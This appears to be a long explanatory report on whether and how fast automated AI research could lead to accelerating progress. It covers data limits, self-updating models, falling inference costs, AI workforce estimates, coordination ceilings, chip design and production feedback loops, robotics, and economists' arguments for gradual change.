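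Forethought concludes that these problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. If the human data is missing at every stage, each stage gets harder by a similar factor. The table illustrates this with four equal steps in capability, each taking half as long as the one before if data were no problem.

| Step | No data problem | Every step takes 50% longer | Slowdown factor grows by half at each step | Slowdown factor doubles at each step |
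|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 10.1 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 7.6 months | 18 months |
| Total | 22.5 months | 33.8 months | 49.2 months | 72 months |

With a constant slowdown, every step still takes half as long as the last, and the whole process takes 11 months longer. But if the slowdown doubles at each step, progress never speeds up. More generally, if each step would otherwise take q times as long as the last and the slowdown factor grows g-fold per step, progress accelerates only when q × g is below 1. When q is 0.9, growth of about 11% per step is enough to cancel the acceleration.

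Even a constant slowdown could interrupt the acceleration if it began partway through. For example, the last step before human level might take 10 months, and the next would normally take 8. If every later step took 50% longer, that next step would take 12 months instead. Progress would slow down once and then speed up again.

Davidson argues that the slowdown has no reason to grow, because people cannot supply superhuman data for either early or later steps. But AI-made data could get worse with each round, because mistakes in one generation's examples can pass to the next. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes this in R-Zero, an experiment in which one copy of a model set problems for another. Scores rose at first, then fell after a few rounds as the AI-made answer labels got worse. The slowdown could also shrink, because a model that learned efficiently would no longer need a large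 library about each new method. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but this is only a judgement.

### Models that update themselves

AI systems have begun to change their own weights or keep notes for later attempts. In SEAL, a system from MIT, a model writes study material about new information and then trains on it. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, accuracy on questions about new facts rose from 32.7% to 47.0%, and success at adapting to reasoning tasks from a few examples rose from 20% to 72.5%. But testing each piece of study material required a separate training run, and repeated updates damaged earlier skills. SEAL's developers recommended keeping facts in an external memory and using weight updates only for lasting changes in behaviour.

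Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let an open model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights by writing code, without any training. The model worked from its marked answers to mathematics problems and could test each edit before submitting it. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That edit changed one setting throughout much of the network, after which fewer answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. The model therefore probably got better at finishing its answers rather than at mathematics. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on each other.

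Smaller models from the same family did badly. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and one with 4 billion broke itself in tests and withdrew.

The large model also repaired a copy of itself in which Fan and colleagues had corrupted one block of weights. It found the repair using only text problems, yet the copy's accuracy on six sets of image tasks rose from 7% to 70%. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because a single fault had disabled both text and image skills, and the model could restore both by fixing it, without having to learn anything new about images.

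Writing notes takes less compute than updating weights, and notes are easier to correct. ACE, a method in which a model maintains a list of tips for itself, improved results on agent tasks by 10.6%. When a model rewrites the whole list every time, useful details gradually disappear, as they did from Patel's session summaries. ACE avoids this by adding or changing individual tips.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, trained small models to write better lists of tips for their own later attempts at a task. They rewarded each change to a list according to how well a fresh attempt went with the new version. On a set of software repair tasks, the best score in three attempts averaged 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.25 when the researchers discarded the tips. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the benefit faded after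 three attempts. Training the models to write tips mattered a great deal. On a test of using everyday apps, a model trained only to do the tasks did worse in eight attempts with its own tips than in eight independent attempts without them.

The trained models wrote useful tips for tasks they had never seen, so their note-taking skill carried over to new tasks of the same kind. But they started each task with an empty list, so they couldn't use notes from earlier tasks. A more direct test of continual learning would let an agent keep its notes through ten different research projects, then compare its work on the tenth with that of an identical agent that starts that project without any notes.

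## Cheap inference

An agent that learned from every project would still change little if each project cost a million dollars to run. Some analyses therefore define the turning point by how much AI costs to run instead of by what it can do. Once a company has paid to train a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. With $1 billion a year, it could run about 270 AI researchers at $10,000 a day each, 27,000 at $100 a day, or 2.7 million at $1 a day, with no improvement in their skill.

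Cheaper inference can also speed up AI research. If AI systems that do research find ways to run AI with less computing, the same chips can run more of these systems. Most models of a software intelligence explosion, including the one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), rely mainly on this growth in the number of AI researchers.

### What a token costs

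The cost of a job is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the cost per token. The cost per token depends on the chips, the size of the model and how well the software keeps the chips busy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the cost per token for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips.

Each time the model generates a token, the rack must move the weights from memory to the processors. At half a byte per weight, that is 500 gigabytes, which takes a little under a thousandth of a second. But one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of many users, which makes tokens far cheaper. By Epoch's formulas, the rack generates about 1,150 tokens a second for a single user and a total of about 670,000 for 870 users, each of whom waits only 1.5 times as long per token. Beyond 870 users, the processors are the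 limit, and adding users slows everyone down without raising the total. Real racks do worse than these ideal figures, and Epoch's estimate of output fell by more than a third when it adjusted its calculation to match real tests.

Long contexts slow inference because the model has to reread stored data about the whole context for every new token. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's newest Nvidia chips could together have generated 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but 500 million with 128,000. Research agents are toward the slower end of this range because they keep long records of code and results.

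Better software can lower the cost of inference on the same chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

### Paying for more thought

A company can partly choose how many tokens to use on a task. It can let a model reason for longer before answering, or have an agent try the same task several times. If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance that at least one works, for ten times the money. If the price then falls tenfold, the company can get that 89% chance for what it used to pay for a single attempt.

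Paying for more attempts only works if the company can cheaply tell which attempt succeeded and the agent has some chance of succeeding. More attempts at the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time would mostly have wasted money.

### How fast prices are falling

In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. That range is too wide to be much use in forecasting. An automated researcher that costs $10,000 a day would cost $1 a day after 4.2 years at the slowest rate or 16 months at the fastest.

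A newer paper, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates that prices have fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a price of $10,000 would fall to $1 in 3.6 years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this is six times as fast as computing has got cheaper, so better hardware can explain only a small part of the decline.

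The price of reaching a given score on a single benchmark can fall much faster than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question, equivalent to a fall of about 80-fold a year.

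These are prices for answering test questions, and companies may have trained small models specifically for that. Nobody has a similar price series for a week of research. The figures also reflect cheaper hardware, which doesn't help a company get more out of chips it already owns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that excludes hardware gains, in which the computing needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls about 3.2-fold a year. With a fixed stock of chips, an AI workforce growing at that rate would still grow fast, but much more slowly than one growing 13-fold a year.

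The stock of chips is growing. In November 2026, Li estimated for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li explains the capacity measure, which also counts memory and communication between chips, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. If software efficiency and capacity both kept growing at these rates, the number of agents the world could run at a fixed level of performance would grow about 15-fold a year.

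Researchers at AI companies are spending more on inference. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has recently been doubling about every month. When a given level of performance gets cheaper, researchers evidently buy more of it or move to a better model. Epoch's May analysis estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly 10-fold a year, much faster than supply. A shortage could therefore raise the price of the best models even while older levels of performance keep getting cheaper.

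### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce one company could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On RE-Bench, models wrote about 5 × 10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which serves as the measure of a researcher's day. Dividing one by the other gives

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in the tokens per day of research, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. All the leading AI companies together have something like 10,000 employees, and not all of those are researchers.

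The method comes from an October 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, which estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens a day's work takes. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, which would be 0.8 to 8 million for a full day.

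OpenAI's spending figures suggest that the lower end of Chan and colleagues' range is more realistic. If a tenth of its researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940. The research organisation runs agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, so each agent workday costs at least $300. Epoch estimates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, which is ten times the RE-Bench figure and would reduce the workforce to 2 million. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports costs of the same order for 100 coding agents, at about $13,000 each per month ($430 a day), or $3,000 ($100 a day) when optimised. These estimates are rough, because eight hours of an agent's running time may produce much more or much less than a person's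 day.

The weakest assumption is that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. New abilities tend to be expensive at first, as o3's were. If the first AI that could replace a top researcher cost 1,000 times as much per day of work as Chan and colleagues assume, OpenAI could still run 20,000 copies. If that number then grew 15-fold a year, it would reach 20 million in about two and a half years. The assumption therefore affects when a huge workforce would be possible much more than whether it would be.

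The estimate also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, most of which serves customers. A company that moved a tenth of that compute to research would keep most of its revenue but get only a tenth of the estimated workforce. It would also have to decide how much compute to reserve for these researchers' experiments.

### How many can work at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any one time. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence.

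Standard growth models have no such ceiling. They allow for diminishing returns, but each doubling of the number of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If a company can run 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, halving their price would not increase its useful research effort. Tools that let it coordinate 200,000 would double that effort.

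The feedback loop then depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard models still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, progress still accelerates without limit, but more gradually. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

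There is a ceiling on how fast AI research can go, because some calculations must wait for earlier ones and researchers must coordinate their work. Trammell expects AI to be much better than people at coordination, since copies can share code, records and everything in their context without any training period. That would raise the ceiling a great deal, but perhaps only once.

Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together. Anthropic's nine Claude agents had this problem on a small scale when they started without separate directions. Companies may eventually be able to train AI teams that are more varied than human teams.

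Trammell argues convincingly that there is a ceiling, but nobody knows how high it is. Past growth gives little guidance because, in his view, most fields have been short of researchers rather than of ways to coordinate them. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. A company with a large budget for agents could do this now.

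### Many weak researchers or one strong one

The estimated number of AI agents is also larger if they run on cheaper models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. How much research they could do depends on whether many weak researchers can replace a few strong ones.

Standard growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues accept that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a genius.

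Tadepalli's model therefore has two separate quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and how much work it supplies on those tasks. If AI can do a share a of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research output compared with that of the human staff alone is

maximum output = (1 / (1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the full model gives these multiples of what the human staff could do without AI:

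| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff | AI labour equal to 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 52 | 62 |
| 95% | 11 | 515 | about 2,170 |

Price becomes the main limit on research output only once AI can do most of the research. Making AI a hundred times cheaper raises output by only about a third if AI can do half the tasks, but 47-fold if it can do 95%. If a company has AI labour equal to only ten times that of its human staff, going from 80% to 95% of tasks hardly raises output, because the company has too few copies to do the extra work.

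Tadepalli reads recent trends as showing that AI research is heading this way. In 80% of simulations, efficiency grew too slowly to keep up with capability and was the tighter limit on a software intelligence explosion. This is the best quantitative support for treating cheap inference as the bottleneck, but it is fragile because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, the capability figure relies on METR's time horizons, and the model leaves out experiment compute. Tadepalli also uses "efficiency" to mean more than a low price, since an AI that does the same task better for the same money counts as more efficient.

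### Cheaper, faster and better copies

When each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten cheap copies of an AI researcher speed up a project less than one copy that works ten times as fast. Suppose a project needs 50 such experiments, each requiring an hour of thought and then three hours to run. One copy would take 200 hours. Nine more copies could work on other projects, but this one would still take 200 hours. A copy that thought ten times as fast would finish it in 155 hours. A copy that thought at the original speed but had better research taste, and so needed only 25 experiments, would finish in 100 hours.

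Faster thinking matters more when experiments are short. If each experiment took six minutes, the original project would take 55 hours. The fast thinker would finish in 10 hours, and the copy with better taste in 27.5.

A company can't easily turn many cheap copies into a few fast ones. In Epoch's idealized calculation for Kimi K2.6, giving the whole rack to one user instead of 870 makes each token cost about 580 times as much, while that user gets tokens only 1.5 times as fast. Large gains in speed have to come from changes such as faster memory, smaller models or better speculative decoding, and the price trends don't measure those gains.

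The time it takes to build and release a new model also limits the speedup. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a feedback loop in which each improvement helps only after it reaches the next generation of models. If an improvement leads to twice as much further improvement in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the gains can at most double every six months, even with an enormous number of researchers. To go faster, the researchers would have to shorten each generation or find improvements that help the next one more.

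## Chip design, chip production and robotics

Better algorithms and more efficient inference let a company do more with the chips it already owns. If those gains run out, further progress will depend on more and better chips. Some forecasters therefore think the decisive capabilities are designing chips and, later, doing the physical work of making them.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits the growth of effective compute into three parts. Compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the last decade, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute takes if some of these trends stop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) equates an increase of that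 size with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, spending and chips | 11.25-fold | 2.9 years |
| Spending and chips | 3.75-fold | 5.2 years |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. At 2.5-fold a year, spending of $1 trillion would reach $98 trillion after five years, which is most of the world economy's annual output. If algorithms also stopped improving, AI progress would depend on improvements in chips, the slowest of the three trends, and speeding up chip research would be worth more than any further gain in coding.

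### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways better AI could lead to still better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and the other parts of AI development that don't involve chips. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by taking over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing all the work from mining the raw materials to building the factories.

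| Loop | Work that AI has to take over | Main delay in each turn | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Months to refit factories, then many months to print chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5-fold |

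A factory can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference to a company that owns a million old ones. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about 12 months to produce as many AI chips as already exist. A company could benefit sooner by using most of the new chips for its largest training run.

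The estimates of how far each loop could go are very rough. The software estimate assumes that training the first AI as good as top human experts takes 10^29 calculations, compared with about 10^24 for a person's learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore give a 100,000-fold improvement, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guess that a further ten-million-fold improvement might be possible. Chips could improve about 100-fold with the current type of technology, and about a million-fold if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use to erase a bit. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth, and far more with solar power from space.

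Forethought bases the chances of acceleration on past returns to research, and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would be 82.5%, even before counting cases where they succeed only in combination. The 75% estimate therefore makes sense only if the same facts would weaken both loops, for instance if ideas turned out to be getting harder to find in every field.

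### How two weak loops can add up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines such combinations with an "innovation network", a growth model in which progress in one kind of research makes other kinds more productive. Better chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software so that the same chips can run even more of them. This paper is the theoretical work on hard-to-automate tasks that Chan and colleagues cite.

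A simplified version of the model keeps only software and hardware research, and holds the number of human researchers and the spending on chips constant. Let s be the share of software research tasks that AI does, and h the share of hardware research tasks. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when software research effort doubles, and R the same number for hardware. Growth then keeps accelerating if

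r × s + R × h > 1

Suppose AI does half of software research and a tenth of hardware research, r is 1.2 and R is 5. Each doubling of the AI workforce then leads to 0.6 doublings of software efficiency (half of 1.2) and 0.5 doublings of hardware efficiency (a tenth of 5). Together these add 1.1 doublings to the workforce, so each round of growth is bigger than the one before. If AI did only its share of the software research, one doubling would lead to 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, and so on, and growth would level off at 2.5 doublings in total, including the first. If it did only its share of the hardware research, growth would level off at two.

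The 1.2 is Forethought's central estimate for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The 5 comes from historical data on hardware, where doubling all research inputs led to about five doublings of compute per dollar. A value of 5 is probably too high here, because those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' work. If R were 3, the sum would be 0.9 and growth would fade.

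Because returns to hardware research are high, automating even a little of it is valuable. If r, the return to software research, were only 0.8, AI could do all software research without making growth accelerate indefinitely. With R, the return to hardware research, at 5, AI would need to do only slightly more than 4% of hardware research as well for growth to accelerate that way.

The full model adds the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research and more chips. In one illustrative case, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output in the model becomes infinite within six years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in goods production.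 If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of 8% would double long-run growth and 13% would make it explosive, though just above 13% the explosion could take many decades.

These thresholds are so low partly because the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between human and AI tasks, which means a shortage of human work never becomes a strict limit. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, further AI labour helps less once the AI workforce in the first example has doubled, and the sum falls from 1.1 to about 0.66. To bring it back to 1.1, AI would have to do about 59% of software research tasks instead of 50%, and 14% of hardware tasks instead of 10%, and its share would have to grow again after the next doubling. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Nobody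 has measured how quickly AI is taking over tasks in chip research.

### What AI has done for chip design

Chip designers used AI well before language models could help them. In 2021 Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned by trial and error to arrange the main blocks of a chip. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips, although other researchers disputed whether it beat the best existing design software. Commercial tools now use similar methods to search huge numbers of design settings. Samsung used one of them, Synopsys's DSO.ai, on its 2-nanometre process and achieved 12% higher performance, 25% lower power use and a 5% smaller area. Software vendors have little reason to publicise the designs their tools didn't improve, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

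OpenAI reports that AI improved its chip designs by up to about 14% on measures of power, performance and area, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026). If compute per dollar rose by the same 14%, that would equal about four months of ordinary hardware progress. A gain of this size would have to recur with every new chip to change the long-run pace of progress.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the best-known recent case of AI-assisted chip design. OpenAI took nine months to get from design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and describes the work as "accelerated by OpenAI models". Jon Peddie Research puts the time at roughly 16 months, which it considers unusually fast for a company's first chip. The two organizations may be counting from different starting points. We can't tell from either figure how long the same team would have taken without AI.

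In OpenAI's tests on three public models, Jalapeño at its peak produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems in the comparison. On Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three models, it also responded 3.4 times faster. A chip that fast would suit projects in which each experiment depends on the last. But these gains come from the whole design, including human decisions and the choice to build a chip only for running models. Jalapeño isn't designed for training, as Axios points out, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia.

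Software improvements reach users much sooner than improvements to chips. GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the programs that run OpenAI's models for customers, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%. OpenAI could then serve 25% more for the same money on the chips it already had.

Faster chip design also does not shorten the manufacturing delay. Suppose a new chip takes nine months to design and 12 months to produce in numbers that match the existing stock. If AI halves the design time, each cycle of design and production takes 16.5 months instead of 21, which is 1.27 times as fast. If design took no time, the cycle would be 1.75 times as fast.

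Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate chip research later than software research, partly because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't develop AI. That obstacle is shrinking for chip design. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants to do the same, so AI companies increasingly have their own records of how experts do this work. The obstacle remains for manufacturing research at TSMC and ASML, where testing an idea also requires a physical experiment.

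### How fast the supply of chips grows

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite. Li gives a more recent figure of 2.6-fold a year, a doubling every 8.7 months, so growth may have slowed. At either rate, the supply is already growing fast without AI doing most of the chip design and production.

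At Genewein and colleagues' long-run rates, more spending accounts for about two thirds of the growth in compute, on a logarithmic scale, and better chips account for the other third. But money can buy chips only as fast as factories and power companies can expand. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency said that the growth of data centres was limited by delays in grid connections and by shortages of memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

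AI-assisted design could help with some of these limits. A data centre that can't get a bigger grid connection could produce perhaps 1.5 times as many tokens by switching to chips that use a third less energy per token. Chips that needed less memory would ease the memory shortage. But better designs would not build packaging plants or shorten the wait for a new power line.

### Robots in factories, laboratories and construction

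Chip factories are already heavily automated. Machines carry silicon wafers between processing steps, because people would be slower and contaminate them. Much of the remaining human work is repairing equipment, installing new machines and constructing the building. These jobs vary more than moving wafers, and mistakes can be very expensive, since one of ASML's most advanced machines costs well over $100 million.

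Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill described robotics in 2025 as a relatively slow area of AI. A robot has to handle objects that slip, bend or are in the wrong place, and it can't practise a task many times on real hardware as easily as a coding agent can rerun a program.

A robot's reliability often matters more than its price. Suppose a robot costs $60,000, lasts 20,000 working hours and performs 200 operations an hour, and a technician earning $40 an hour needs five minutes to resolve each failure.

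| Success rate per operation | Failures per hour | Robots one technician can look after | Cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 6 | $9.67 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 60 | $3.67 |

Halving the price of the less reliable robot would save $1.50 an hour, while making it fail a tenth as often would save $6. On a building site the difference could be greater, because a failure may delay other tasks or damage finished work.

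Some laboratory work is easier to automate because an instrument can immediately show whether an attempt succeeded. Huxiu describes an experiment in which a system called JARVIS went through the whole cycle of work on a 60-hertz filter by itself. In the first round, the filter weakened the signal by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its original amplitude. Research on chip manufacturing rarely gives results this quickly, because bringing a new technology into a factory takes months.

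### Whether robots come too late to matter

If the software loop is strong enough, AI progress could speed up greatly before robots have built a chip factory. In the three years a factory might take to build, a company could train 12 successive models at three months each. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar forecast, in which robotics may take longer but automating AI research is "enough to kick off intense feedback loops", and the automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems.

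An AI that was very good at planning could also get physical work done without robots, by directing human construction workers and technicians as managers do now. A shortage of capable robots would hold back chip production only once companies couldn't hire or train people quickly enough. In 2026, shortages of chip packaging, memory and grid connections are more pressing.

The opposing argument is that research alone doesn't produce chips. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically even if AI did none of the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it without automated production.

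Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because physical production doesn't suffer from ideas getting harder to find. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as materials last. If the robots also get better, output more than doubles. Scarce minerals could reduce these returns, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

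Even with strong returns, growth could start slowly. If robots and factories took two years to double in number, production would grow about 1.4-fold a year, well below the recent growth in chip supply. But today's growth depends on AI taking a larger share of the world's spending every year, which has to stop eventually. Robots that build robots would enlarge the economy that pays for the chips. The doubling time could also become much shorter. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that fruit flies, which build small brains from scratch, can double their numbers in about a day under good conditions. Flexible computer chips may be much harder to produce than fly brains, though, so this is only weak evidence about factories.

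How early robotics matters depends on how far software gains go. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, rapid software progress slows after about a 1,000-fold gain. If companies could no longer raise their spending by then, another 1,000-fold gain would take 17 years at the historical rate of chip improvement, unless AI sped up chip research or robots made many more chips. In a faster scenario, software improves more than a million-fold over months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip research and factory construction before the software gains run out. Physical production would still limit progress, but by then AI would have far better designs for robots and factories than anyone has now.

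## The case that no single capability is the tipping point

Every capability considered so far runs into another limit. A company that automates coding would still be short of chips for experiments, and millions of cheap AI researchers would be hard to coordinate. Gradualists expect that removing each limit will expose another, so AI progress will speed up gradually or not at all. They have quite different reasons, and some have held up better than others.

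### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, and others describe production as a chain with "weak links", in which output depends mainly on the task that has improved least. This applies the reasoning behind Amdahl's law to organisations and whole economies.

Suppose a research team has 12 people. Five write code for experiments, at two experiments a month each. Four choose experiments and interpret the results, at three a month each. The other three check experiments, at six a month each. The team's chips can run 15 experiments a month. The table shows how many experiments each part of the work allows per month, and how many the team completes.

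| What has improved | Coding | Choosing and interpreting | Chips | Checking | Experiments completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| AI does the coding | no limit | 12 | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| AI also chooses and interprets experiments | no limit | no limit | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Experiments also need half the compute | no limit | no limit | 30 | 18 | 18 |

Three major advances together raise output by only 80%, and none raises it by more than 25%. If they came a year or two apart, nobody would notice a tipping point.

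But the example assumes that the five programmers have nothing to do once AI takes over their work. If four of them start choosing experiments and one starts checking, the team can choose and check 24 experiments a month. If they also halve the compute each experiment needs, the chips can run all 24. Automated coding then leads to 24 experiments a month instead of 12, because the team has reorganised around it. AI companies are young and control their own working methods, so they can probably reorganise faster than most employers.

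The weak-links argument also implies that progress would jump once AI could do every task, including finding ways to need fewer chips, because no human task would then hold the team back. People might later call the last skill AI gained the bottleneck capability, although it would have mattered so much only because AI already had the others. So the argument is good evidence against an early tipping point, but not against a late one.

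### Broad automation instead of automated research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that automating all R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they expect much larger gains from automating ordinary jobs, and they doubt that automating AI R&D alone would speed up AI progress dramatically.

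Their economic argument starts with US output per hour of work, which has risen by about 1.9% a year since 1988. They attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private R&D. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so automating ordinary work would be worth more than automating R&D.

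However, these figures are for R&D at its past speed. If R&D went ten times as fast and its contribution rose in proportion, it would contribute 4 percentage points of productivity growth a year, about twice today's total. Diminishing returns would probably reduce that, but a small part of the economy can become very important if it speeds up enough. An AI company that wants better models also has reason to automate its research first, even if automating office work would add more to national output.

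Their argument about AI R&D is stronger. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett point out that research also needs experiments. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far good ideas can replace them.

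Nobody has a good estimate of that elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Barnett mention a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing and say that an elasticity this low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. The table shows why, using Redwood Research's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute.

| Increase in research labour, with the same compute | Speed of research if the elasticity is 0.7 | Speed of research if the elasticity is 1 |
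|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100-fold | 4.5 times | 12.6 times |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6 times | 45 times |
| Unlimited | 6.4 times | unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.7, going from ten times the labour to a thousand times only about doubles the speed of research. But manufacturing may be a poor guide, because a research team can often test an idea on a much smaller model, whereas a car factory can't make a car from a tenth of the steel. Even the ceiling in the table is high, since research going six times as fast for only a year or two would be a dramatic acceleration by most people's standards.

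Erdil and Barnett also predicted the order in which AI would take over jobs. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six, while the others needed physical work, long projects or coordination with people. They concluded that by the time AI could do all of R&D, it would already have automated a large share of ordinary work, and everyone would have noticed.

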